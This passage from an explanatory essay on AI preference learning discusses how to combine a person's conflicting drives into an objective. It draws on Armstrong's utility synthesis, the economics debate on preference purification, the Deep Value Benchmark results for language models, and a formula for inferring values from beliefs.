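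Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a minimum requirement can violate the independence axiom. Suppose the employee wants to maximise approval, but only if her average rest is at least 0. A quiet dinner is worth 1 for approval and 0 for rest, while a late party is worth 3 for approval and −1 for rest. She prefers the dinner, because the party fails her condition. Now suppose she spends half her evenings asleep by nine, which is worth 0 for approval and 1 for rest, and chooses between dinners and parties for the other half. With dinners, she would average 0.5 for approval and 0.5 for rest. With parties, she would average 1.5 for approval and 0 for rest. Both meet the condition, so she now prefers the parties. This reversal violates independence, but many sensible people think a late night is fine if they make up for it with an early one.

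Attitudes to risk can cause a similar problem. Someone may prefer a life that reliably brings a total reward of 5 to one with an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually represent caution about money by making each extra dollar count for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no second reward function can represent this kind of caution about the total reward accumulated over time, at least if the discount factor is 0.5 or more and the function has to work whatever sequence of events is possible.

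People care about what they could do as well as what they do. An employee may want to be able to leave her job even if she never leaves. In one fully known environment, a designer could express this preference by rewarding every situation from which she could leave. But no single reward function would express it in every environment. Her behaviour might not reveal the preference either, because people may turn up to work every day whether or not they value the option to leave.

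Skalse and Abate point out that most methods that learn rewards assume an ordinary reward function, so their models of human behaviour are misspecified for goals like these. How much harm this does is an open question. Giving friendship a very large weight will produce much the same behaviour as giving it strict priority until a large enough temptation arises, so a weighted sum may well be adequate in familiar circumstances and fail in unusual ones.

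### Synthesising a utility function

Stuart Armstrong has proposed a method for building one utility function from a person's many contradictory preferences. Its raw material is the partial preference, a comparison in someone's mind between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong looks for these in people's mental models because, as he and Mindermann proved, behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences. Treating the contents of those models as preferences is a normative assumption, as he acknowledges. In outline, the method is to:

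1. Ask the person short hypothetical questions to find out which situations they prefer and how strongly. Long or leading questions might create preferences that weren't there before.
2. Group similar answers, and extend each group into a ranking of all outcomes in that one respect.
3. Put the rankings on a common scale, multiply each by its strength and add them.
4. Adjust the weights to reflect the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, and add the rankings again.

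Armstrong expects most conflicts to end in compromise, because the sum favours outcomes that do fairly well on several rankings. In his example, an altruist with murderous urges could combine charity work with aggressive online games. The method is also meant to filter out false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected, the utility function includes the wish for happiness and respect but not the wish for the date.

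The result of summing drives depends on the common scale chosen for them. The online essay *Toy model piece 2* considers a world of 100 people and two preferences about it. Under the first, more smiles are always better, while under the second, it is creepy if 95 or more people are smiling, and each further smile makes it worse. The essay scales each preference so that its best outcome is 1 better than its average outcome. Each smile then adds 0.02 under the first preference, and each smile after the 94th subtracts about 4.8 under the second. With equal weights, 94 smiles are best, and 100 would be best only if the second preference had less than 0.42 percent of the weight of the first.

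The essay calls this choice of scale somewhat arbitrary, but defends it because it gives a lot of influence to preferences that rule out only a few outcomes. A more serious problem is that the average depends on which outcomes the designer includes. If we leave out every outcome with fewer than 50 smiles, the 0.42 percent becomes about 1.6 percent, although nothing about the person has changed.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot has a meta-preference that only the bins should matter, which is stronger than its preferences about the conveyor belt and cancels them completely. It also has a weaker meta-preference that eggs and cubes should matter equally, which only moves their weights closer together. Similarly, the employee might wish she cared less about her colleagues' opinions, and the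 method would reduce the weight of approval in line with the strength of that wish. If she also wanted to settle contradictions by careful reasoning, the method could treat that as a meta-preference too, as *Toy model #6* discusses.

The method also fills gaps in the robot's preferences. The robot has no preference between an egg on the conveyor belt and an egg elsewhere, so the method assigns the two categories the same average value. As a result, some positions on the belt count as better than being off it, which the essay acknowledges is odd. Gaps in human preferences may be much harder to fill. For example, someone may care about conscious experience wherever it occurs but have no idea how to tell which physical systems are conscious. Grouping that person's answers to hypothetical questions won't reveal which systems are.

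Armstrong's utility function can depend on the whole history of the world, so Skalse and Abate's limits on Markovian rewards don't apply to it. It also need not be a plain sum. For example, the robot's preference for contributing as much as a second robot is represented by a smoothed minimum of their two contributions. But Armstrong builds the function from a person's preferences at about one time, which gives that time the same authority as the first day in Pitis's example. He notes that a shorter period would give more influence to passing urges, while a longer one would leave more room for the person's values to drift or be manipulated.

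### If people are not coherent

Armstrong doesn't claim that people have utility functions. He wants to construct one because he thinks it would be more stable than other kinds of preference when an AI system modifies itself, and easier to transfer to new situations. He also expects that people would almost inevitably disagree with a machine that told them what they really preferred.

Bowling and colleagues point out that biased behaviour doesn't make a goal incoherent, since a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That seems true of Alice and her paper. But some departures from the axioms may survive any amount of reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that representing values as utilities ignores the possibility that some values are incommensurable, and they deny that people or AI systems are required to follow expected utility theory. Suppose someone can't decide whether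 to become a nurse or a musician. If they were merely indifferent, an extra $100 a year for nursing would settle it. For most people it wouldn't, so they neither prefer one career nor are indifferent between the two, which violates the completeness axiom.

The best argument for coherence is that incoherence can leave people worse off by their own standards, as when someone never stops playing. But a person can avoid this without a single utility function, for example by following a rule of playing only on Sundays.

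A learner could therefore keep a range of weights instead of settling on one complete objective, and act only when the same option is best under all of them. If approval matters to the employee between half and twice as much as rest, going to the dinner for an hour is at least as good as staying all evening or not going, whichever weights in that range are correct. The learner can recommend it without knowing the exact weights. If she can only stay all evening or not go, the better choice depends on the weights, and the learner should ask her.

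A learner could also represent a floor or a strict priority directly. Skalse and Abate cite existing reinforcement learning algorithms for both, and suggest that a more general algorithm could handle any rule for combining drives that varies smoothly with how well each is satisfied. An assistant could then treat seven hours of sleep as a requirement rather than trading it against approval.

Pitis suggests limited commitments for drives that differ in patience. Playing once and then working for 30 days is better by the first day's standard than always working, whatever happens afterwards. An assistant could help the agent stick to that plan and then reset both weights to 1, so the agent would play one day in every 31.

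## Whether combining drives differs from reverse-engineering them

To combine drives, a learner needs a rule, such as a weighted sum, a floor or a strict priority. It could reverse-engineer the person, which means recovering their drives and the combination rule they actually use. Or it could look for the rule that best tracks the objective, even if the person has never followed it. For some people both approaches give the same rule, but for others a learner can reverse-engineer the person completely and still not find the rule that best tracks the objective.

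### Cake and salad

Suppose someone chooses lunch by taste and health, each scored out of 10. At the counter they weight taste at 0.8 and health at 0.2, but on reflection they endorse weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

| | Taste | Health | Total with the weights they use | Total with the weights they endorse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| Salad | 4 | 9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A learner with a perfect model of this person would serve cake, making every lunch 3.8 points worse than it could have been by the weights the person endorses. It would choose cake whenever it estimated the weight on taste at more than about 0.57, so a rough estimate of 0.7 would lead to the same lunch. A learner that badly underestimated the weight at 0.5 would serve salad. More data would correct its estimate and cause it to switch to cake, which is worse by the endorsed weights.

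The choices alone give little sign of a problem. If the person follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they take the cake on 96 percent of days, which looks like a firm preference.

The two tasks coincide when the person already combines their drives as they would endorse. This may be true of someone who has spent years settling on a diet they are happy with, and a learner can then rely on their behaviour, which is plentiful. The tasks also coincide if drives are part of what the person values, not just training signals or evidence, and the strength of each drive determines how much it should count. The weight of 0.8 could not then be wrong, because there would be no further standard to judge it by. Both conditions are needed, because if drives are values but their strengths are on arbitrary scales, the drive that usually prevails may not be the one that should count most.

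Even when the rules differ, they often lead to the same choice. A mango that scored 10 for taste and 9 for health would beat or equal both other lunches on each score, so it would win with any positive weights. Many everyday choices are probably like this. An assistant that only copies a person could therefore serve them well for a long time before anyone noticed it had learned the wrong rule.

### Evidence for the endorsed rule

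When the rules differ, a learner could look at how the person's choices turn out. If it can measure how someone feels the afternoon after each lunch, it can find the weights that best predict a good afternoon. But somebody has to decide which outcomes to measure. The cake would score higher on enjoyment at the table, while the salad would score higher on a blood test a year later.

Regret can narrow the range of possible weights. Suppose the person regrets a lunch exactly when the weights they endorse favour the option they turned down. If they choose cake over salad and regret it, their endorsed weight on taste must be below 0.57. If they choose a curry that scores 7 for taste and 8 for health over the salad, and don't regret it, the weight must be at least 0.25. A few more lunches could narrow the range further, as long as regret does follow the endorsed weights.

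The learner could also ask for a considered judgement, perhaps by having the person plan next week's lunches. Planning ahead removes some temptation but not all of it, because current hunger can still affect the choice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

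These kinds of evidence may also share errors, since a wish to seem disciplined could affect both what someone plans and what they say they regret. Each also requires a normative assumption, for example that plans count for more than impulses, because behaviour alone can't separate values from errors.

### The case for a single task

The best argument against the distinction is that the faculty that endorses some weights and rejects others is also part of the person. Whatever in their brain makes them regret the cake, praise the salad and resolve to do better has causes and effects, just as a craving does, so a learner can study it in the same way. A model that predicts someone's lunches but not their regrets is incomplete, and a learner that completes it will also find the weights of 0.3 and 0.7. On this view, learning to combine drives is only a more thorough kind of reverse-engineering.

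This seems right about the evidence, because nearly everything a learner could use to find the endorsed rule is a fact about the person, including how they would react to new information. With a good enough model of the person, the learner could add new information to it and see what the person would then endorse.

The completed model contains both the weights behind what the person chooses and the weights behind what they endorse. It correctly predicts that the person will take the cake at one o'clock and regret it at three, but those predictions don't determine which weights an assistant should use to order lunch. Someone has to specify that the weights behind what the person endorses take priority. That instruction could be very short, but the learner can't get it by modelling the person more accurately.

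A defender of the argument could reply that the model also includes people's views about which of their faculties to trust. If the person thinks that their afternoon self knows best, the learner can find that out. Relying on these views would be reasonable for many people, but it assumes that the views outrank the faculties they concern, and someone with an eating disorder may sincerely trust the wrong faculty. The person's answer may also depend on when the learner asks.

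The two tasks can use mostly the same evidence, but the second also requires a decision about authority. How much that decision matters depends on whether people have stable weights that they endorse, which economists have debated for years.

### Preference purification

Economists traditionally measure a person's welfare by how well their preferences are satisfied, and infer those preferences from choices. Inferring them is difficult when choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues discuss, students given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, typically valued the mug at only $3.12. Both groups could end up with the same things, so the difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show which price is mistaken.

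Preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, is a common response. The economist tries to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if they had reasoned without error, and uses those preferences to measure the person's welfare. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of nudging, attribute errors to limited attention, information, cognitive ability and self-control. They imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is on prominent display. The director has to put something at the front, so she should arrange the food to make customers better off by their own judgement. To do that, she needs to know the weights customers endorse as well as the ones they use.

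Some economists purify preferences by modelling the distortion explicitly. In one model of consumer choice, a rational consumer gives each attribute of a product a constant weight, while a real consumer gives extra weight to attributes that stand out. In the lunch example, a display that draws attention to taste might raise the weight on taste from 0.3 to 0.8. An economist who knew how displays affect attention could work backwards to 0.3. Other economists suggest a similar method for a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and overweights losses, correct for both, and choose the treatment that the corrected preferences favour.

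Both methods reverse-engineer the person first and then correct the result. The correction works only if undistorted weights exist underneath, and Infante and colleagues argue that we are not entitled to assume they do. They say purification treats each person as if they contained an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. No economist thinks people are literally built like this, but without such an agent, there is no reason to expect that removing a person's errors would leave a single stable ranking.

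"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" makes the point with a thought experiment about Joe, an ordinary man who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but perfect information, intelligence, memory and self-control, so he knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. If this knowledge doesn't settle how to weigh enjoyment against health, he still feels Joe's inclination towards the item at the front and breaks no rule of reasoning by acting on it. His choices can therefore depend on the display even though he never makes a mistake.

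Identifying the inner agent with the slow process in two-process models doesn't solve the problem. The fast process evolved first, and the slow one may have developed to support it when it runs into difficulty. If so, we have no obvious reason to expect the slow process to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, customers who fail to find the cheapest tariff have made a mistake. Everyone can rank the tariffs by price, but there is no similar standard for ranking an apple against a chocolate bar.

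### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman questions these criticisms in *On the Econ within* (2016). According to his critics' reply, also titled *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), he describes a Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, so we can infer that he really prefers fruit. Hausman holds that this inference does not require assuming an inner agent, since it relies only on facts about Joe.

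Infante and colleagues reply with a fuller description of Joe. He thinks health and small pleasures both matter. He admires people who keep their resolutions but thinks life should have some spontaneity. When he is hungry and looking at a cake, he weighs these considerations and decides to have it. When he is looking at his waistline in the mirror, he weighs them differently and regrets the cake. But if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Regret therefore depends on context as much as choice does. Asking Joe which context best represents his true self does not solve the problem, because his answer may also depend on the context in which we ask.

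Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. His critics respond that it is often unclear what an unbiased presentation would be. For example, people sometimes choose one of two options but put a higher price on the other when they price each separately, and neither procedure is obviously biased.

The mirror example shows that regret does not automatically reveal Joe's preferences, but a learner could collect more evidence than either side uses. It could ask Joe about the cake when he is hungry, full, at work, on holiday and with friends. If he would rather have had the fruit in nearly all of these contexts, the cafeteria looks like the exception. If his answers divide evenly, he probably has no settled view. Counting contexts assumes that agreement across them matters, but many people would accept that more readily than the claim that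 Joe's judgement at the mirror is always right.

### Consistency as the standard

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by replacing a procedural view of rationality with a structural one. On the procedural view, a preference is rational if the person reached it by reasoning correctly, so economists have to assume an inner reasoner that produces the purified preferences. On the structural view, rationality concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. For example, it is irrational to intend to stay healthy and believe that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to you, but not intend to choose fruit.

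For Beck, a person's purified preferences are the ones they would have if they satisfied all such requirements but their attitudes otherwise stayed as close as possible to their actual ones. The economist rearranges the person's existing attitudes rather than looking for something hidden beneath them. Purified preferences can therefore exist in principle even if no part of the person's mind has ever produced them.

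This avoids the inner agent, but there may be several equally small ways to make someone consistent. Joe could choose the fruit, or he could weaken his intention from staying healthy to staying fairly healthy. The result also depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose he eats cake at eight lunches out of ten. A learner that looks for the consistent pattern requiring the fewest changes to his choices will conclude that he should always have cake, since that changes two lunches and always having fruit changes eight. Beck's definition covers all of Joe's attitudes, including his intentions, so using it could reverse this result. But the learner would then need to know how many changed lunches count as much as one changed intention.

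Beck accepts that structural rationality may not single out one set of preferences, and that it is not obvious why preferences nobody has should matter to a person's welfare. Beck proposes treating purified preferences as evidence about welfare and adding widely shared beliefs about what is good for people. This is sensible, but it means the economist relies partly on beliefs that don't come from the person.

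### When there is no unique rule to find

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) argues that purification can fail even if rationality does require complete and consistent preferences. That requirement may imply that Joe ought to settle on precise weights, but it doesn't imply that any particular weights are already his. His existing attitudes may be compatible with several sets of weights, and rationality doesn't require him to pick one over another.

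Her examples involve renting a flat, where someone cares about size, commuting time and closeness to nature but has no exact view of how they trade off:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

A person who prefers whichever of two flats has more advantages will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. These preferences form a circle, so they can't all be right. The person could break the circle by caring more about size, commuting or nature, but there may be no fact about them that determines which of these they should choose.

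The same could be true of lunch. Suppose that Joe's attitudes determine only that taste should get between 0.4 and 0.7 of the weight. Cake and salad are equal at 0.57, which is within that range, so there is no answer to which he should have. An assistant that steered him towards the salad wouldn't be correcting a mistake. Thoma worries that economists and officials fill such gaps with their own values, and notes that writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option.

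She suggests either using methods that leave some options unranked or openly adopting a standard that isn't purely the person's own. One existing method sets aside clear mistakes, then ranks two options only if the person chooses consistently between them across contexts. Asking people to settle their own preferences would be impractical for an economist studying a whole population, but it seems much more practical for an assistant serving one person. But if Joe responds by choosing a weight of 0.5, he may be deciding what he values instead of reporting it, so the learner should be careful not to push him towards an answer.

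Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe the general difficulty in terms of four axioms in *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*. Roughly, these are that:

- the standard for a person's welfare is their own preferences
- their choices don't depend on the context
- what is good for them doesn't depend on the context either
- their choices are the guide to what is good for them

If Joe's choices change with the display, the second axiom is false. The third and fourth then conflict, because a standard that follows his choices must also change with the display. Purification keeps the third axiom, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that purification has limited justification once behaviour depends on context. They conclude that there might be no general strategy for inferring people's true preferences from inconsistent ones. Methods could still work in particular cases, such as energy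 tariffs.

### Testing what language models infer from choices

In the lunch example, the learner already knew that the relevant features were taste and health. A real learner also has to infer which features matter, and it may attach the right weights to the wrong ones. Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to practise family medicine. An assistant could infer either that the patient values understanding their options or that they like family doctors, and it would recommend different specialists depending on which it inferred.

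Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, use this ambiguity to test language models. They first tie a deep value to a surface feature, then separate them:

1. The model reads between 5 and 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always prefer an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that is fair and writes informally.
2. The model then has to predict a new choice in which the features have changed places. One system avoids harm but writes informally, and the other is fair and writes formally.
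3. If the model predicts that the user will pick the system that avoids harm, it has generalised from the value. If it predicts the formal one, it has generalised from the style.

There were eleven deep values, including fidelity, justice and tradition, and twenty pairs of surface features. The scenarios came from eight areas in which companies sell AI assistants, such as healthcare, finance and law. The main experiment produced about 105,000 usable answers. This table gives the share of predictions that followed the deep value, including results from two further versions of the prompt:

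| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the deep value | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |
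| All models | 30% | 33% | 25% |

Every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Giving a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Models also did worse when they reasoned step by step, perhaps because they often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning. They followed tradition in 51 percent of cases, and followed fidelity and self-improvement least often.

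A model with a low score isn't necessarily making an error. The user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so preferring the deep one is a normative assumption built into the benchmark. The ordinary prompt is also about what the user would choose, which depends on the rule they use rather than the one they would endorse, and some people do choose by style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the scores.

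The results with explicit instructions are harder to explain away, because the instructions leave no doubt about what the model should do. When the researchers told models which values the options embodied, the models matched options to values accurately. They seem to recognise values well enough when someone names them, but struggle to work out which value lies behind a series of choices. It would help to know how people do on the same task. In a related test, human participants made the expected prediction 91 percent of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred.

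The test is also a deliberate worst case, since real values and surface features rarely correlate perfectly. It covers models from April 2025 or earlier, which learned about each user only from examples in the prompt. Newer models, or ones trained specifically for the task, could do much better or fail in other ways.

### Inferring values from other values

A learner that knew why someone preferred an option would be less likely to mistake a surface feature for a value. De Font-Reaulx proposes that learners should represent these reasons explicitly and use them to infer some values from others. The total worth V of an outcome o is:

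V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome o for itself. Each x is something else they care about, and Impact is the difference they believe o makes to x. If they think o makes x more likely, they value o more when they want x and less when they don't.

Miriam is deciding whether to get a flu vaccine. Suppose that having the flu is worth −50 to her and not having it is worth 0, and that she believes the vaccine would reduce her risk from 10 percent to 4 percent. The vaccine's impact is (−50 × 0.04) − (−50 × 0.10) = 3. If the injection itself is worth −1, getting the vaccine is worth 2 in total, so she gets vaccinated.

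The learner can also work backwards from Miriam's choices. If it sees her get the vaccine and knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes injections, it can infer that the flu is worth less than about −17 to her, since otherwise the injection wouldn't be worthwhile. It can then predict that, discomfort aside, she would value a mask that reduced her risk of flu by three percentage points at 0.5 or more, even if it has never seen her wear one.

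This offers a partial route from the rule a person uses to one they might endorse. Suppose that our cake eater gives health a low weight because they believe that diet makes little difference to it. The learner can replace that belief with a more accurate one and recalculate, without changing anything the person values for itself. In this case the better rule really does come from understanding the person in more detail. (As with the misinformed smoker, somebody would still have to decide whether to act on the corrected belief.)

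The method is less useful against a craving. If the learner has recorded the craving as something the person values for itself, the formula will treat it as a reason to value other things. A learner that wrongly concluded that an employee valued approval above everything would then infer that she valued flattery, expensive clothes and whatever else she thought would win approval.

De Font-Reaulx supports the proposal by pointing out that people can predict strangers' values, even about things those strangers have never considered. He also cites neuroscience research that explains motivation in terms of expected value. This evidence makes it plausible that many values have this structure, but it doesn't show how accurately a machine could use it. Statistical methods already predict some preferences well, as when a music service recommends an unfamiliar band based on what other people like.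 He expects these methods to fail for highly personal or unprecedented outcomes.

Researchers could test this by asking people about some of their values and beliefs, then using the formula to predict how those people would rate outcomes they had never faced. If de Font-Reaulx is right, the formula should predict ratings of unprecedented outcomes more accurately than a statistical method does, though perhaps not ratings of music.

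A stricter test would change one belief and check whether the right values changed with it. If Miriam learned that the vaccine didn't work against this year's flu, its worth to her should fall from 2 to −1, while her wish to avoid the flu should stay the same. The formula would do badly for people who come to value a means for its own sake, such as someone who keeps saving long after they have any use for the money. If many values are like that, the learner will have to learn each one separately.
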